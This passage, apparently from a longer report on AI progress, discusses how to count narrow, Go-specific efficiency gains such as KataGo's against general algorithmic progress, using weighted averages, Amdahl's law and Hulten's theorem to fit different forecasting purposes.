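AlphaZero's main training run in Go took about 41 years of chip time, and ELF OpenGo's took about 74 years of graphics-processor time. Wu's concentrated work on Go produced KataGo, which took 1.4 years, and several people used its code to train programs to strong amateur level within days on one graphics processor. Measured on a log scale, more than half of KataGo's gain came from methods that Wu classed as general, so concentrated work on one problem can also produce general methods.

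The difference matters for predicting when AI will take over a task. Suppose a job costs $300,000 a year with a general method and $60,000 with a person. If general progress halves the cost of AI every year, AI becomes cheaper after about 2.3 years. If engineers can also cut that cost by a factor of 3 with methods that work only for this job, AI becomes cheaper after about nine months. A forecaster who left out narrow methods would predict this about a year and a half too late.

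Go is relevant here even if none of its methods transfer to other domains. KataGo's game-specific factor of about 2.6 is one example of how much engineers can save when they concentrate on a single domain. It may be unusually high, because games have fixed rules and quick, exact measurements, and because programmers have studied Go for decades. Engineers also have to repeat the work for every job, which may not be worthwhile for small ones.

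This argument therefore supports a limited use of narrow gains. They can reduce the compute needed for a particular task below what general methods alone would achieve, but they don't make it fall faster across all tasks unless engineers keep finding new gains in most domains. The commenter similarly conceded that general methods probably still matter more for forecasting, because they start the process for each task.

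### Narrow tricks and general rules

A narrow method can also lead to a general one. KataGo's ownership target, for example, led to Wu's rule about predicting the parts of an outcome. Wu adds that others have probably found the rule before and that it won't always apply.

Chollet is more pessimistic that narrow work will lead to general methods. He argues that people who concentrate on one task take whatever shortcuts are available, and that there is "no clear path from the specific to the general". Research on games has produced some work that spread widely, such as temporal-difference learning, and some that could not, such as completed endgame tables. Nobody has counted how often narrow methods lead to general ones.

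The possibility that a game-specific method will later help elsewhere is a good reason to fund research on games, but it doesn't justify counting the original gain as general. If Wu's rule later halves the compute needed to forecast deliveries, that gain will appear in measurements of delivery forecasting. Anyone who had already counted KataGo's factor of 1.65 for the ownership and score targets as general would then count the same idea twice.

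### Weighting gains by breadth

Instead of including or excluding a gain completely, a forecaster can weight it by how many domains it affects. The geometric average introduced earlier does this. Written as a product of the gains g_d, each raised to the power of its weight w_d, it is

$$G_{\text{index}} = \prod_d g_d^{\,w_d}$$

Take ten domains with equal weights. A narrow method gives a gain of 4 in one domain and nothing in the others, while a broad method gives a gain of 1.2 in all ten. The index is

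$$4^{0.1} \approx 1.15 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1.2^{10 \times 0.1} = 1.20$$

The broad method counts for slightly more, although people working in the first domain would prefer the narrow one. The narrow method would need a gain of 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, to count equally.

One can also ask how much compute a developer would save on a fixed amount of work. If the work initially takes one unit of compute in each domain, the narrow method reduces the total from 10 units to 9.25, a gain of 1.08. In general,

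$$G_{\text{workload}} = \frac{1}{\sum_d w_d / g_d}$$

where w_d is now the share of compute that each domain used before the improvement. Even a method that made the first domain free would leave nine units of work, so the gain can never exceed 10/9, or about 1.11. Computer scientists know this limit as Amdahl's law.

| Improvement | Geometric index | Saving on a fixed workload |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 4 in one domain with weight 0.1 | 1.15 | 1.08 |
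| Factor of 100 in that domain | 1.58 | 1.11 |
| Factor of 1.2 in every domain | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Factor of 4 in one domain with weight 0.6 | 2.30 | 1.82 |

The last row shows that the ratings depend heavily on the weights. A forecaster who gives one domain 60% of the weight will rate the narrow method far above the broad one under either rule.

Computer designers argued over the same choice when rating a computer's speed with one number. Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, holds that the real measure is the time a computer takes to finish a given set of programs. In one example, a computer finishes two equally large programs in 1 second and 1,000 seconds, and another finishes them in 10 and 100. The geometric mean rates the two computers as equal, although the first takes 1,001 seconds in total and the second takes 110. Smith calls the geometric mean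 "consistently wrong" and recommends total time or the harmonic mean of the speeds, which corresponds to the workload formula above.

A textbook section, *Choosing the Right Mean*, shows that those two computers would be equally fast only on a workload that runs the first program 100 times more often than the second. With three or more computers, in general no workload fits the geometric mean. The section recommends measuring how often people run each program and weighting the programs accordingly.

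Smith's argument is decisive, and the workload formula is right, if the developer's workload stays the same. But people often do more of something when it takes less compute, and a fixed workload then understates the benefit. Suppose a developer allocates a fixed share w_d of the compute budget to domain d. After a gain of g_d, the same compute produces g_d times as much work there. If the overall value is the product of the amounts of work in each domain, each raised to the power of its share, it rises by exactly the geometric index, which is therefore the right measure for this developer.

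### How economists add up uneven progress

Economists face this problem when they measure productivity, because computer manufacturing can improve much faster than haircutting. Their basic result is Hulten's theorem, which weights each improvement by spending. *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025) illustrates it with a technology that accounts for a fifth of an economy's spending. If its productivity falls by 10%, total output falls by about 2%, a fifth of 10%.

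For growth rates, the theorem says that

$$\text{aggregate productivity growth} = \sum_i \frac{M_i}{Y}\,\gamma_i$$

where γ_i is the rate at which industry i improves, M_i is the value of everything the industry sells, and Y is the value of the economy's final output. As *How production networks amplify economic growth* (2018) explains, these weights add up to more than 1, because industries sell to one another as well as to consumers. Suppose final output is worth 100, and power companies sell 10 to households and 30 to other businesses. Power has a weight of 0.4, not 0.1, because cheaper power also makes other goods cheaper to produce.

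The same reasoning can apply to AI. Multiplying matrices is a narrow task, but every large neural network does it constantly, so a faster method could save compute in almost every domain. Automated programming can reduce the cost of building other AI systems. Both deserve more weight than their direct use by customers would suggest. Choosing moves in Go contributes to almost nothing else, and few people spend much on it, so its weight in an index based on spending would be close to zero.

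Hulten's theorem is exact only for small changes. For a 10% gain in one of ten equal domains, the geometric index and the workload formula both give an overall gain of about 1%, so the choice between them hardly matters, but it does matter for a fourfold gain. Baqaee and Farhi extended the theorem to larger changes in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (2019) and found that the result also depends on how easily people can substitute one product for another.

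A standard economic formula includes this effect:

$$G = \left(\sum_d w_d\, g_d^{\,\sigma - 1}\right)^{1/(\sigma - 1)}$$

The number σ, the elasticity of substitution, is higher when people switch more readily to whatever has become cheaper. At σ = 0 they don't switch at all, and the formula becomes the workload formula. As σ approaches 1, it becomes the geometric index. For the fourfold gain in one of ten domains, the results are:

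| Willingness to switch | σ | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.08 |
| Enough to keep spending shares constant | 1 | 1.15 |
| High | 2 | 1.30 |

The broad method gives 1.20 in every row, and the narrow method gives more than that once σ exceeds about 1.4. A σ that high is realistic if the domains are alternative ways of doing the same thing, such as two methods of designing a drug, but not if a job needs all of them. A robot that recognises objects perfectly but can't hold them is of little use, so someone who wants a household robot should use a value near zero.

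Choosing the weights still requires judgement. Chollet regards valuing one range of tasks over another as entirely subjective, and spending figures only partly avoid this problem because they measure what people buy now, not what they will want from better AI. But if a forecaster publishes the weights, readers can substitute their own, which they can't do when the weighting is implicit in a decision to include or exclude Go.

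### A rule for each purpose

The arguments conflict less once the purpose of the estimate is clear. For KataGo, the purpose affects how much of the measured gain of 9.1 should count. By Wu's labels, that gain consists of a general factor of about 3.6 and a Go-specific factor of about 2.6.

Someone working out the cost of one application should count every gain that applies to it, however narrow. For a company that wants a Go program, the right figure is 9.1. This is Chollet's exception for people whose goal is the task itself. For a company that wants a chess program, neither 9.1 nor 3.6 is right, because Braun found that some of KataGo's general methods brought no clear benefit in chess.

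**Forecasting general AI** calls for a weighted average. Suppose Go is one of ten equally weighted domains. If the general methods carry over in full to the other nine, the geometric index is

$$3.56 \times 2.56^{0.1} \approx 3.9$$

If the general methods don't carry over at all, the figure is 9.1 to the power 0.1, or about 1.25. Giving the Go-specific factor a weight of zero, which is more realistic, lowers the first figure only from 3.9 to 3.6 and the second from 1.25 to 1. In either case, the result depends much more on how well the general methods transfer than on how the forecaster treats the narrow ones.

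The right average depends on the forecast. A forecast of total computing costs for a fixed set of jobs should use the workload formula, while one in which people shift towards cheaper uses should use a formula that allows for substitution. Breakthroughs missing from the record and the savings engineers could make by concentrating on each new task need separate estimates.

An estimate of returns to research should include narrow gains in full, as Erdil and colleagues did for Stockfish, along with the research behind them. Removing the narrow gains while still counting all the research would make the returns look too low. If a program's efficiency doubles six times while cumulative research doubles six times, r is 1. Excluding two of those efficiency doublings as narrow, without excluding any research, would reduce r to 0.67.

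| Purpose | Narrow gains | What else the estimate needs |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one application | In full if they apply to it, otherwise not at all | The gain from general methods in that application |
| Progress in general AI | In proportion to the weight of their domain | Evidence of transfer, and an estimate for missing breakthroughs |
| Returns to research | In full | All the research that produced them |

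Researchers can serve all three purposes by publishing broad and narrow gains separately. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* separates scores on the ARC puzzles in a similar way, with one category for general-purpose language models and another for systems that contestants built specifically for the competition under tight limits on compute. Readers can look at the purpose-built systems to find the cheapest way to solve the puzzles, or ignore them if they are interested in general ability.
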